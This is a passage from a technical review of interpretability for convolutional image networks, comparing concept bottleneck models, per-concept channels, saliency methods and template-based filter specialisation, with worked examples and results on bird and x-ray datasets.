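# Assigning one concept to each convolutional channel: methods, evidence and limits

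## Channels, neurons and concepts in an image network

A convolutional neural network, long the standard model for recognising images, turns a picture into a label through many layers of intermediate numbers. Most of those numbers have no agreed meaning, so it is hard to explain why a network labelled one photograph "crow" and another "cuckoo". One remedy is to fix the meaning of some of them beforehand. The designer lists concepts, which here means properties that a person can name and check, such as "red leg" or "striped wing", and trains part of the network to detect each one. Usually each concept gets a single number. Some researchers instead give it a whole channel, a grid of numbers laid out over the image, hoping the grid will show where the leg is as well as whether it is red. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about whether any success is due to the grid itself.

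### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer takes a stack of grids of numbers as input and outputs another stack. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the basic step, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, slides across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one output number. These numbers, arranged by position, form a channel. Each filter produces a separate channel. If the input has several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a colour photograph, the filter has a separate grid of weights for each one, and the layer sums the results.

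For concreteness, suppose a 5 by 5 input $X$ records how red each patch of a picture is, and a thin red strip (a leg, say) runs down part of the fourth column. The filter $W$ has positive weights in its middle column and negative weights on either side, so it picks out thin vertical strips:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

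The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the output is 3 by 3. At the bottom right the strip lies under the middle column of the filter and the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. One step to the left, the strip lies under the filter's right-hand column and the sum is −3. Networks usually follow this step with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output before and after the ReLU is:

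$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&2\\0&-2&4\\0&-3&6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&4\\0&0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

If a filter of width $k$ moves across an input of width $i$ in steps (strides) of $s$, with $p$ zeros added to each side of the input, the output has width $\lfloor (i+2p-k)/s \rfloor + 1$.

A layer with $D$ filters therefore produces $D$ channels on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures this as a cube, with image position along two axes and the channel along the third. Even in VGG-11, a fairly simple image network, the last cube has 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or 25,088 numbers.

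### What "neuron" refers to

Researchers use the word "neuron" for different parts of this cube. Many mean a whole filter together with the channel it produces (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). In the example above, that channel is all nine numbers of $A$. Others mean one position in a channel, such as the 6 in the corner. In a fully connected layer, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a separate weight and adds the results into one number. In Feucht and Bau's example, inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give 0.666 after the ReLU.

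From here on, "channel" means the whole grid, "cell" means one position in it, and "unit" means one output of a fully connected layer. A concept neuron is a single number, usually the output of such a unit, that training ties to one concept. A concept channel is a channel that training ties to one concept. Its grid of values, before being reduced to a score, is the concept map. Although a cell is also a single number, no one proposes storing a concept such as "red leg" in one cell, so the relevant comparison is between a channel and a fully connected unit.

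A fully connected unit and a convolutional filter differ in how they treat position and in how many weights they have. The output of a fully connected unit doesn't depend on which inputs are neighbours, so it stays the same if the inputs and their weights are shuffled in the same way. A filter applies the same weights at every position and keeps the results in spatial order. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the size of the first fully connected layer in VGG-11 as 25,088 by 4,096, so each unit there has 25,088 weights. A 3 by 3 filter over the same 512 channels would have 4,608.

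### Receptive fields and pooling

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the input image that can affect it. In the example it is a 3 by 3 patch, but it grows as layers pile up. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

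$$r_0=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)+1$$

Two layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 give each output cell a receptive field 5 pixels wide. Raising the stride of the first layer to 2 increases the width to 7. For Inception-v3, a much deeper network used in most of the bird experiments below, Araujo and colleagues compute a width of 1,311 pixels, with the centres of neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. The usual input is only 299 pixels wide, so every cell in the last grid can draw on the entire photograph, and a high value in the cell over a bird's leg doesn't prove that the leg produced it.

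Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field influence it more than pixels at the edge because they reach it by more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian (bell curve) and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. A cell's position in the grid is therefore a reasonable, though not certain, clue to position in the image.

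To turn a channel into one score, most designs use global average pooling, which replaces the grid by its mean:

$$s_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k$ is channel $k$. For the example map the mean is 12/9, or about 1.33. If the red strip moves one column to the left, the values 2, 4 and 6 move to the middle column of the map, but the mean stays the same. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed the operation for classifiers and counted this insensitivity to position as an advantage. The network's last layer had one channel per category, and the means went directly into the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the test error was 10.41%, compared with 11.59% with a fully connected layer in its place and 10.88% when that layer also had dropout, a standard guard against overfitting. Lin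 and colleagues described the resulting channels as confidence maps for the categories. The error rates measure only classification, so they don't show whether the high values fell on the right part of the picture.

### The concept bottleneck model

Concept neurons usually appear in a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out in general form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the model, $g$, maps an image $x$ to $k$ concept scores. A second part, $f$, maps those scores to a class, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$ and $f$ receives information about the image only through the concepts. One can easily build such a model by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to $k$ units and training each unit to match one concept. The design is attractive because a person can correct the concept scores. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for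 a bone spur can overwrite that score and see how the diagnosis changes.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far each predicted concept is from its label, and the class loss $L_Y$ does the same for the class. Koh and colleagues combine them in different ways:

- *Independent* training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to the true concepts. At test time $f$ has to work from the predictions of $g$ instead.
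- *Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $j$ runs over the concepts and $\lambda$ sets how much they count.

The errors below were measured on a bird dataset, with Inception-v3 as the basis of $g$ and a single linear layer as $f$. The standard model was not trained on concepts, so its concept error comes from a linear probe, a simple model fitted afterwards to predict concepts from its activations.

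| Training | Class error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda=0.01$) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard model | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Concept scores in a jointly trained model can carry information unrelated to the concept, even though joint training looks best among the bottleneck models here. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this on knee x-rays by training models with only one concept each. It compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.44 to 0.50 on the grading scale, and the oracle's was 0.59 to 0.80. A model using the concept alone can't beat the oracle, so the joint model must have been passing other information about the grade through the concept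 score. Independent and sequential training stayed much closer to the oracle. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that independent training has a different drawback, because $f$ is trained on clean concepts but then receives noisy ones.

Neither loss contains a term for location. The image-level concept labels record that a red leg is present, but not where it is. A model could therefore drive both losses to zero while inferring the leg colour from the feathers. Ruling that out in training would require extra information, such as region labels (masks, boxes or points that mark where the concept appears).

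### The CUB birds

Most of the evidence on concept channels comes from the dataset in that table, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts annotated each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Many of these attributes are different values of the same property, so wing colour has separate attributes for red, brown and other colours.

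The annotations are noisy because people describe the same feature differently, for example calling a belly red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. All training photographs of a species therefore share the same concept labels, even when a branch hides the bird's leg. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 concepts. CUB also includes outlines of the birds, but Koh and colleagues used these to paste birds onto new backgrounds for a separate robustness test, not to teach the model where concepts are.

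### How researchers check where a concept score comes from

A concept neuron has no map to inspect, so researchers compute a saliency map afterwards. Saliency maps score each part of an input image by its influence on an output, which can be a class score or a concept score.

The simplest method is the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel of a given image, which requires one backward pass through the network. For each pixel they keep the largest absolute value across the three colours. A large value means a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. To check that these maps carry information about location, they added a colour-based segmentation step and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error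 of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had used location labels.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, as though $x$ had made no difference. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real image $x$:

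$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score and $i$ indexes the pixels. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so $x$ receives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. The attributions always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that integrate along a path, only the one that uses a straight line treats interchangeable inputs alike. The user still has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that uniqueness results of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

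Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on the channels of a convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, then averages it over each channel to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per channel. It sums the channels with these weights, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the resulting map, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k)$, to the size of the image. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 before stretching for the networks in the paper, but it located objects somewhat better than plain gradients did, with a top-1 localisation error of 56.5% against 61.1% on the same network. These errors are for whole objects, and a bird's leg is a much smaller target. For a concept channel whose score is its own mean, Grad-CAM at that layer gives the positive part of the concept map, up to a constant factor.

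Activation maximisation starts from noise or a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit, cell or channel responds strongly. The resulting picture is supposed to show what that part of the network detects.

### Three views of the concept channel

In *Discerning Deep Learning Final Report*, a student project at the University of Southern California, Klein, Rane and colleagues argue that a channel stores a concept better than a concept neuron does. They suspected that a fully connected layer picks up correlations across the whole picture, such as between leg colour and feather colour, and that a single node has too few weights to encode a complete concept. So they gave each concept its own 3 by 3 filter and averaged the resulting channel to get a score, expecting the convolution to preserve spatial information.

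A sceptic would reply that the training signal matters, not the shape of the layer. The labels carry no location, and the network averages each channel into one number before the loss applies, so training does not directly reward high values over the leg rather than the tail. If concept maps do land in the right place, the sceptic would attribute this to region labels or some other spatial term in the loss, and would expect a channel trained without them to do no better than a concept neuron.

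One channel may also be the wrong unit for a concept, however good the labels are. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet, an earlier relative of Inception-v3, has several channels for floppy ears, which differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. It suggests that channels often act together and make more sense as a group. But GoogLeNet was trained without concept labels, so these channels are evidence of how a network spreads out a concept that has no assigned channel. They are weaker evidence about how much of a concept one channel could hold if it were trained to do so.

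## The case for giving each concept its own channel

In concept bottleneck models, a concept score can match its label while depending on the wrong part of the picture. The concept channel was meant to fix this fault, which matters when a person tries to correct the model. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the class predictor learns what a concept score means from the scores it receives in training. If the "curved beak" score tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the picture, the class predictor learns to use it as evidence of species. A user who inspects the beak and overwrites the score is then entering a value for the beak's shape, but the class predictor treats it as a measure of those other signs.

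### Concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the bird

Margeloiu and colleagues exposed the fault with saliency maps. They trained the bird model jointly and independently on the usual 112 concepts, then traced each concept score back to the pixels using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. For a property with several values, such as wing pattern (solid, spotted, striped), they made one map per value and averaged these into a summary map.

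The "wing pattern" maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model, and the "bill shape" maps also fell largely outside the bill. Both models had predicted the concept correctly on all of these training images, so difficult or misread photographs don't explain the poor localization. The class loss doesn't explain it either, because the independent model's concept predictor is trained without it.

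This is still a small number of pictures judged by eye, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Later work makes the finding more credible. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) trained four models based on a different network, VGG-16, and examined them with a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Relevance again spread over the whole bird, often with a peak at the eyes. Concepts with similar scores, such as a brown crown and pointed wings, had similar maps.

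Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example that doesn't depend on saliency. A standard model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for one bird. When they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

### The one-concept test on knee x-rays

In the x-ray experiment, jointly trained models with one concept beat an oracle given that concept's true value. This result concerns what information a score carries, regardless of where in the image that information comes from. Margeloiu and colleagues averaged the errors over five random initialisations, with standard deviations below 0.01, so chance differences between training runs can't account for the gap.

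With all ten concepts, the oracle's error drops to 0.16, because together they nearly determine the grade. The joint model's error is 0.44 to 0.50 with a single concept and still 0.42 with all ten. Removing nine of the ten concepts therefore raises its error only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it predicts the grade from the concepts.

Sequential training reduces this leak but probably doesn't remove it. The sequential model also beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the tenth, even though its concept predictor had never been trained on the grade. A likely reason is that the predicted score varies continuously while the true concept takes only a few values, so the score can reflect differences in severity that the label leaves out.

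The x-ray test supports concept channels less strongly than the saliency maps do, because the mean of a channel is also a single continuous number, and a joint loss could push information about the grade into it just as easily. A channel might plausibly fix the location problem, however.

### The Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model

Klein and colleagues worked on that problem in an undated course report whose newest references are from 2022. They tried three changes: the Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model, a decision tree as the class predictor, and a model that compares images with example patches of each concept.

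They suspect that the standard model's fully connected concept layer picks up correlations across the whole picture, and that one unit has too few weights for a complete concept. These suspicions can be called the mixing hypothesis and the capacity hypothesis.

Their design, one 3 by 3 filter per concept followed by global average pooling, addresses both. Before pooling, the concept map for concept $k$ is:

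$$A^k = W_k * z + b_k$$

Here $z$ is the stack of channels coming out of the main network, $W_k$ is the filter for concept $k$, $b_k$ is a constant, and $*$ is the sliding multiplication. Klein and colleagues drew on class activation mapping, an earlier technique that shows where the evidence for a class lies by adding up a network's last channels, each weighted by its contribution to that class. Lin and colleagues used the same layout, with categories instead of concepts.

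Klein and colleagues used the cleaned-up CUB labels, with 4,796 photographs for training, 1,198 for validation and 5,794 for testing. They copied the settings of their baseline, a standard concept bottleneck model, using batches of 64 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01. They trained only the part of the model that predicts concepts, since nothing else differed from the baseline. The class loss therefore could not distort the concept scores, but there is no figure for how well the model identifies species.

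### Do the two hypotheses fit the standard model?

The hypotheses turn out to describe two different baselines. Suppose both models use Inception-v3, as the borrowed settings suggest. For a 299-pixel image its last layer gives 2,048 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, and a concept score could come from that grid in three ways:

| How the score is computed | Weights per concept | Separate weights for different positions |
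|---|---|---|
| Fully connected unit on the whole grid | 131,072 | Yes, for all 64 cells |
| Fully connected unit on the averaged channels | 2,048 | No |
| 3 by 3 filter, then averaging | 18,432 | Only within the 3 by 3 window |

Taken literally, the mixing hypothesis applies to the first row. But a unit in that row has seven times as many weights as the filter, so its problem can't be a lack of capacity. The capacity hypothesis fits the second row, where the filter has nine times as many weights as the unit, but there the concept layer has no access to individual positions because they have already been averaged.

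The standard model belongs in the second row. Huang and colleagues describe it as averaging the last grid before the concept layer, and they suspect that this averaging distorts the concept predictions because it blends features from different regions. The concept-channel model also averages, but one step later. Averaging and filtering are both linear, so changing their order makes little difference by itself. In their own design, Huang and colleagues scored each learned part by its best-matching position instead of its mean.

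Results from other networks also count against the mixing hypothesis. The VGG-16 models of Furby and colleagues end in three fully connected layers, while the standard bird model averages first. The saliency maps covered the whole bird in both cases, so the choice between these layouts doesn't seem to explain that coverage.

A rival explanation is that the labels cause the problem. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, changed the data but not the architecture. They generated 10,000 images of three playing cards each, drawn at random from the full pack, with one concept for each of the 52 cards. All the labels were correct, every labelled card was visible, and no two concepts regularly appeared together. The models had no location labels or concept channels, yet over five training runs most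 concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card.

So a single number per concept is enough, at least in easy conditions. The card results also show that neither a fully connected concept layer nor a shortage of weights is sufficient to cause the fault. But a printed card is a much simpler target than a bird's leg, and a better layout might still help where concepts are correlated.

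A modified form of the capacity hypothesis has some independent support. Saralajew and colleagues compared models in which all concepts share one set of features with models that compute separate features for each concept. With a ResNet50 network, separate features raised concept accuracy from 82.5% to 95.8%. This supports giving concepts their own weights, but the size of the gain probably depends heavily on the scoring rule. Their models score a concept by the angle between two vectors, ignoring length, which makes it difficult for one shared vector to match several concepts at once. Ordinary models share features and still reach about 95% or more. Higher accuracy also didn't guarantee better location, because even when Saralajew and colleagues restricted each separate feature to a small patch of the image, scores for body, wing and tail concepts still came mostly from the head.

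### Accuracy and speed of training

The concept-channel model predicted 96.7% of concept labels correctly, compared with 97.1% for the baseline. With 112 concepts per bird photograph, the concept-channel model made about 3.7 mistakes per photograph and the baseline about 3.2. Klein and colleagues considered the two models' performance similar, and noted that they had not tuned the new model's settings, whereas the baseline's were already tuned.

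That reading seems right. Koh and colleagues reported a concept error of 3.4% for the same standard design, or 96.6% accuracy, plus or minus 0.2 points (two standard deviations) across random seeds. So two groups training the same design got results half a point apart, which is more than the gap between the channel model and its baseline. Klein and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so that gap doesn't support any finer conclusion.

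They also report that the channel model converged slightly faster, based on one plot of validation accuracy against epochs (passes through the training data). They don't quantify the speed-up or report repeated runs. Even if the speed-up is real, it could come from the larger number of weights, and it has no bearing on where in the input the model's evidence lies.

High accuracy on these labels is slightly awkward for a model that is supposed to be faithful to what is visible. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concepts at about 1 to 9, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. More importantly, the labels are the same for a whole species, so a model that recognised the species could get all 112 concepts right without detecting any of them in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels agree with what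 annotators recorded for the individual photograph on only about 82% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, so a perfect observer might score higher than 82%. But a model at 96.7% is almost certainly inferring some concepts from the species, including ones that the photograph doesn't show. This applies equally to the channel model and the baseline.

### The leg-colour maps

The main claim for the channel model therefore rests on its saliency maps. Klein and colleagues show that, for several leg-colour concepts, these maps highlight the lower body, where the legs are, while the standard model's maps miss the legs. They conclude that the new design mitigates the problem Margeloiu and colleagues found.

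The comparison is seriously flawed because the two sets of maps come from different training runs by different people. The researchers had trained a standard model and could have computed its maps, but they used maps from Margeloiu and colleagues instead. The difference between the two sets could therefore be due to the layout, the run or the way the maps were made.

The choice of saliency method can shift the result noticeably. In 2023 experiments, Furby and colleagues measured how far the most salient pixel lay from the annotated body part. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. With Integrated Gradients, on the same model and images, it was about a third greater for most parts. Klein and colleagues don't name their saliency method in their text, so it is unclear whether the maps they compared were made the same way.

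The examples are also few, and all concern leg colour. The lower body includes the belly and the base of the tail as well as the legs, and the perch is usually close by. Maps for other concepts on the same bird would help show whether the leg-colour channels depend on the legs. If the map for "crown color" also highlighted the lower body, the shift would be only weak evidence that they do. Another useful check would be to cover the legs and see whether the score drops, as Huang and colleagues did with the head.

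A concept channel's distinctive output is its concept map, which is available before averaging and needs no saliency method. Klein and colleagues also don't show any of these maps, which is odd given the argument for the design. They suggest trying Grad-CAM in future, which would give much the same result at that layer.

They could have scored location without new annotation. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts and records whether each is visible, and Furby and colleagues used these annotations to measure distances. Klein and colleagues had also cropped 10 to 20 example patches by hand for each of the 112 concepts, for their patch-based model. A fair test would have required training both designs several times, applying the same saliency method to both on the same held-out photographs, and reporting the distance to the annotated part. It would also have required a version with 1 by 1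 filters, because the design changes both the layout and the number of weights, and either could explain an improvement.

### The generated images

Klein and colleagues also used activation maximisation to produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen filter. They show two, one for upper-body colour and one for the beak, and describe the results as "not human identifiable". They did not test this with other viewers, so it is only their own judgement, but it is unlikely to be biased in favour of the model they built.

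They noticed that the patch of colour was more concentrated for the upper body than for the beak, and guessed that this was because photographers tend to put the body in the middle of the frame. They attributed the poor legibility to the complexity of the birds. Pictures of this kind are often hard to read whatever the layout, so the failure is not strong evidence against concept channels. But it leaves the leg-colour maps as the only positive evidence about location. *Interpretable Prototype Bottleneck Model*, an undated project page by Rane, Klein and colleagues, presents the patch-based model and doesn't mention the channels.

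### A similar design with a location score

Better measurements exist for a closely related design. In *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) gave each of 398 phrases from descriptions of the CUB birds its own 1 by 1 filter and averaged the resulting channel. For each filter, they took the ten test images with the highest activations and checked whether the most active region overlapped the right body part and matched the phrase.

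When they trained the filters only to classify the birds and detect the phrases, 78.8% of these associations were correct, averaged over five runs. This is stronger evidence for channels than the leg-colour maps, because it is a count over many filters and the training used no location labels. Without a concept-neuron baseline, however, we can't tell whether the channels were responsible.

Most training images with the phrase "red leg" also had "white patch", and the filter for "red leg" responded to the white patch instead. Wickramanayake and colleagues corrected this with an extra loss that ties each channel to the meaning of its phrase and contrasts images that have the concept with images that lack it. The share of correct associations rose to 84.1% with no change to the channel layout.

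## Training filters to specialise without concept labels

Wickramanayake and colleagues used phrases to fix what each filter should detect. Other researchers have tried to make filters specialise using only ordinary class labels. They add a term to the training loss that pushes each filter towards one part, one class or one recurring pattern. After training, a person looks at each filter and names what it responds to. A designer can't specify a "red leg" filter in advance this way, but these experiments help to show how much training can achieve by constraining the shape of a channel's grid without concept labels.

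### Location templates

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) noted in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* that a single filter in a late layer can respond to both a cat's head and its leg. They wanted each filter to respond only to one part of one kind of animal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) described the same method with more control experiments in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*.

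For a channel on an $n$ by $n$ grid, the method defines $n^2$ templates. Each one describes the ideal map for a part located at a particular cell $\mu$, and its entry at position $(i,j)$ is:

$$T_\mu(i,j)=\tau\,\max\left(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert (i,j)-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\;-1\right)$$

The distance counts steps along rows and columns, $\beta$ is about 4, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant, $0.5/n^2$. One further template, the negative template $T^-$, has $-\tau$ in every cell and represents an image in which the part is missing. On a 3 by 3 grid, the templates for the centre and the bottom right corner, followed by the negative template, are:

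$$\tau\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\tfrac13&-1\\-\tfrac13&1&-\tfrac13\\-1&-\tfrac13&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-\tfrac13\\-1&-\tfrac13&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The score for how well a map fits a template is the sum of each cell multiplied by the matching template entry. The table lists this score for four maps, each with values that add up to 12. One is the map of the thin red strip, which has 2, 4 and 6 down its right-hand column.

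| Map | Fit to the best location template | Fit to the negative template |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in a single cell | $12\tau$ | $-12\tau$ |
| Red strip (2, 4, 6) | $2.67\tau$ | $-12\tau$ |
| 6 in each of two opposite corners | $0$ | $-12\tau$ |
| 1.33 in every cell | $-5.78\tau$ | $-12\tau$ |

All four maps have the same mean, so global average pooling would give them the same score. The templates give a higher score to the single peak and penalise spread. A blank map scores zero on every template, which makes it the best possible fit to the negative template.

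The filter loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in this case how much the map reveals about where the part is:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the filter's maps for the training images. The likelihood $p(x\mid T)$ is $e^{\text{fit}}$, scaled to sum to 1 over those maps, and $p(x)$ is the average of this likelihood over the templates. The prior $p(T)$ is the same for all $n^2+1$ templates under the published settings. Because the loss compares maps across images, a filter that gave the same map every time would have zero mutual information, however sharp its peak. The loss falls only if the peak moves from image to image and disappears from some of them.

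Zhang and colleagues show that minimising this loss reduces uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and, if it does, which cell contains the part. In practice they approximate the gradient. They assign each filter to the category whose images activate it most. For an image of that category they use the template centred on the map's highest cell, and for any other image they use the negative template. Each training step changes a cell roughly in proportion to its template entry. In the red-strip map, the 6 goes up, the 4 goes down slightly, and the 2 goes down three times as much as the 4. If the image shows another category, all three go down.

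The design also has a mask, which works separately from the loss. On every forward pass, in training and in use, the network multiplies the map by the template centred on its highest cell and sets negative results to zero. On the 3 by 3 grid, this leaves only the peak. On a 14 by 14 grid, the mask would keep a diamond of 25 cells around the peak and set the other 171 to zero.

### What the measurements showed

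Zhang and colleagues modified four networks: VGG-16, the smaller VGG-M and VGG-S, and the older AlexNet. In each, they converted the top convolutional layer into an interpretable one and added another interpretable layer above it. For most tests, they trained a separate network to tell each of six animals in the PASCAL VOC Part dataset from random images. The dataset includes outlines of body parts, which they used only for evaluation.

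Their first measure, part interpretability, adapts Network Dissection, which scores filters by their overlap with labelled regions. It keeps the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations and scales them up to the size of the image. The filter matches a part if the overlap between these activations and the part is more than 0.2 of their combined area. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best part. The average score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet. VGG-S improved less, from 0.257 to 0.390, and its score for sheep fell. These scores use the maps after masking, so some of the gain may arise because masking deletes activations far from the peak.

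The other measure, location instability, avoids that problem because it uses only the position of the highest cell. If a filter detects a bird's shoulder, the distance from its peak to the bird's head should vary little between pictures. For filter $f$ and landmark $k$, the instability is the standard deviation of that distance over images $I$:

$$D_{f,k}=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_I\left[\frac{\lVert p_k-p(\hat\mu)\rVert}{\sqrt{w^2+h^2}}\right]}$$

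Here $p_k$ is the landmark's position, $p(\hat\mu)$ is the position of the peak, and the denominator is the diagonal of the image. Averaged over filters and over three landmarks (head, neck and torso), the results from the 2019 paper were:

| Network | Ordinary | With an extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
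| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The modified networks are clearly more stable, mostly because of the mask. The filter loss contributes almost nothing to this in the top layer. The mask probably helps because the layers above it receive only the patch around the peak, so a filter that peaks somewhere uninformative is of little use to the classifier. Some of the improvement also comes from extra depth. On the CUB birds, adding an ordinary layer to VGG-16 lowered instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two-thirds of the way to the modified network's 0.076.

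The loss also reduced instability in the lower of VGG-16's two interpretable layers, from 0.134 with the mask alone to 0.126. It raised the share of activation that already lay inside the mask's patch from 37% to 57%, although that is close to what the loss directly optimises. It also made filters more specific to one category. In a VGG-16 trained on all six animals with a softmax, the average peak was about 21 times as high on a filter's own category as on the others, compared with 11 times without the loss.

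Zhang and colleagues expected that specialising the filters would slightly reduce accuracy. VGG-16's accuracy at distinguishing one animal from random images fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, which more than triples the error rate. But its accuracy at distinguishing the six animals from each other rose from 89.71% to 91.60%. They suggest that filters with clear meanings make later training easier. They give no accuracy for an ordinary network with the extra layer added, so that layer could also explain the gain.

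Zhang and colleagues labelled the filters by hand in a separate step. For the bird network, they labelled 36.5% of the filters "torso", 21.2% "neck", 19.2% "head" and only 5.8% "foot". For horses, 75% were "torso". The training favours parts that help classification, so someone who needs leg filters may get very few, and the loss does not train any of them to register the leg's colour.

### Concepts that the templates exclude

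If a bird's two legs are far enough apart to fall in distant cells, a filter that responds to both produces the two-corner map in the first table, and the loss pushes one of the peaks down. Zhang and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that two filters might represent the left and right eyes, whose surroundings are mirror images. They think a pattern that repeats across an object is more likely to be a low-level texture than a part. The method also assumes that each image contains only one object.

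The method works less well for texture and overall colour. A filter for "brown all over" should produce something like the flat map, which fits every location template badly, and the mask would cut it down to one patch anyway. The 2019 paper lists being unsuitable for textures as one of the method's drawbacks. Many of the CUB attributes are colours and patterns, including the wing patterns "spotted" and "striped", so this limitation rules out much of the vocabulary that concept bottleneck models use.

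Later work dropped the templates. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper that Quanshi Zhang co-wrote, say that the earlier filters could represent only parts in "ball-like areas". Their method sorts the filters into groups $A_1,\dots,A_K$ and minimises:

$$-\sum_{k}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(A_k,A_k)}{\mathrm{sim}(A_k,\Omega)}$$

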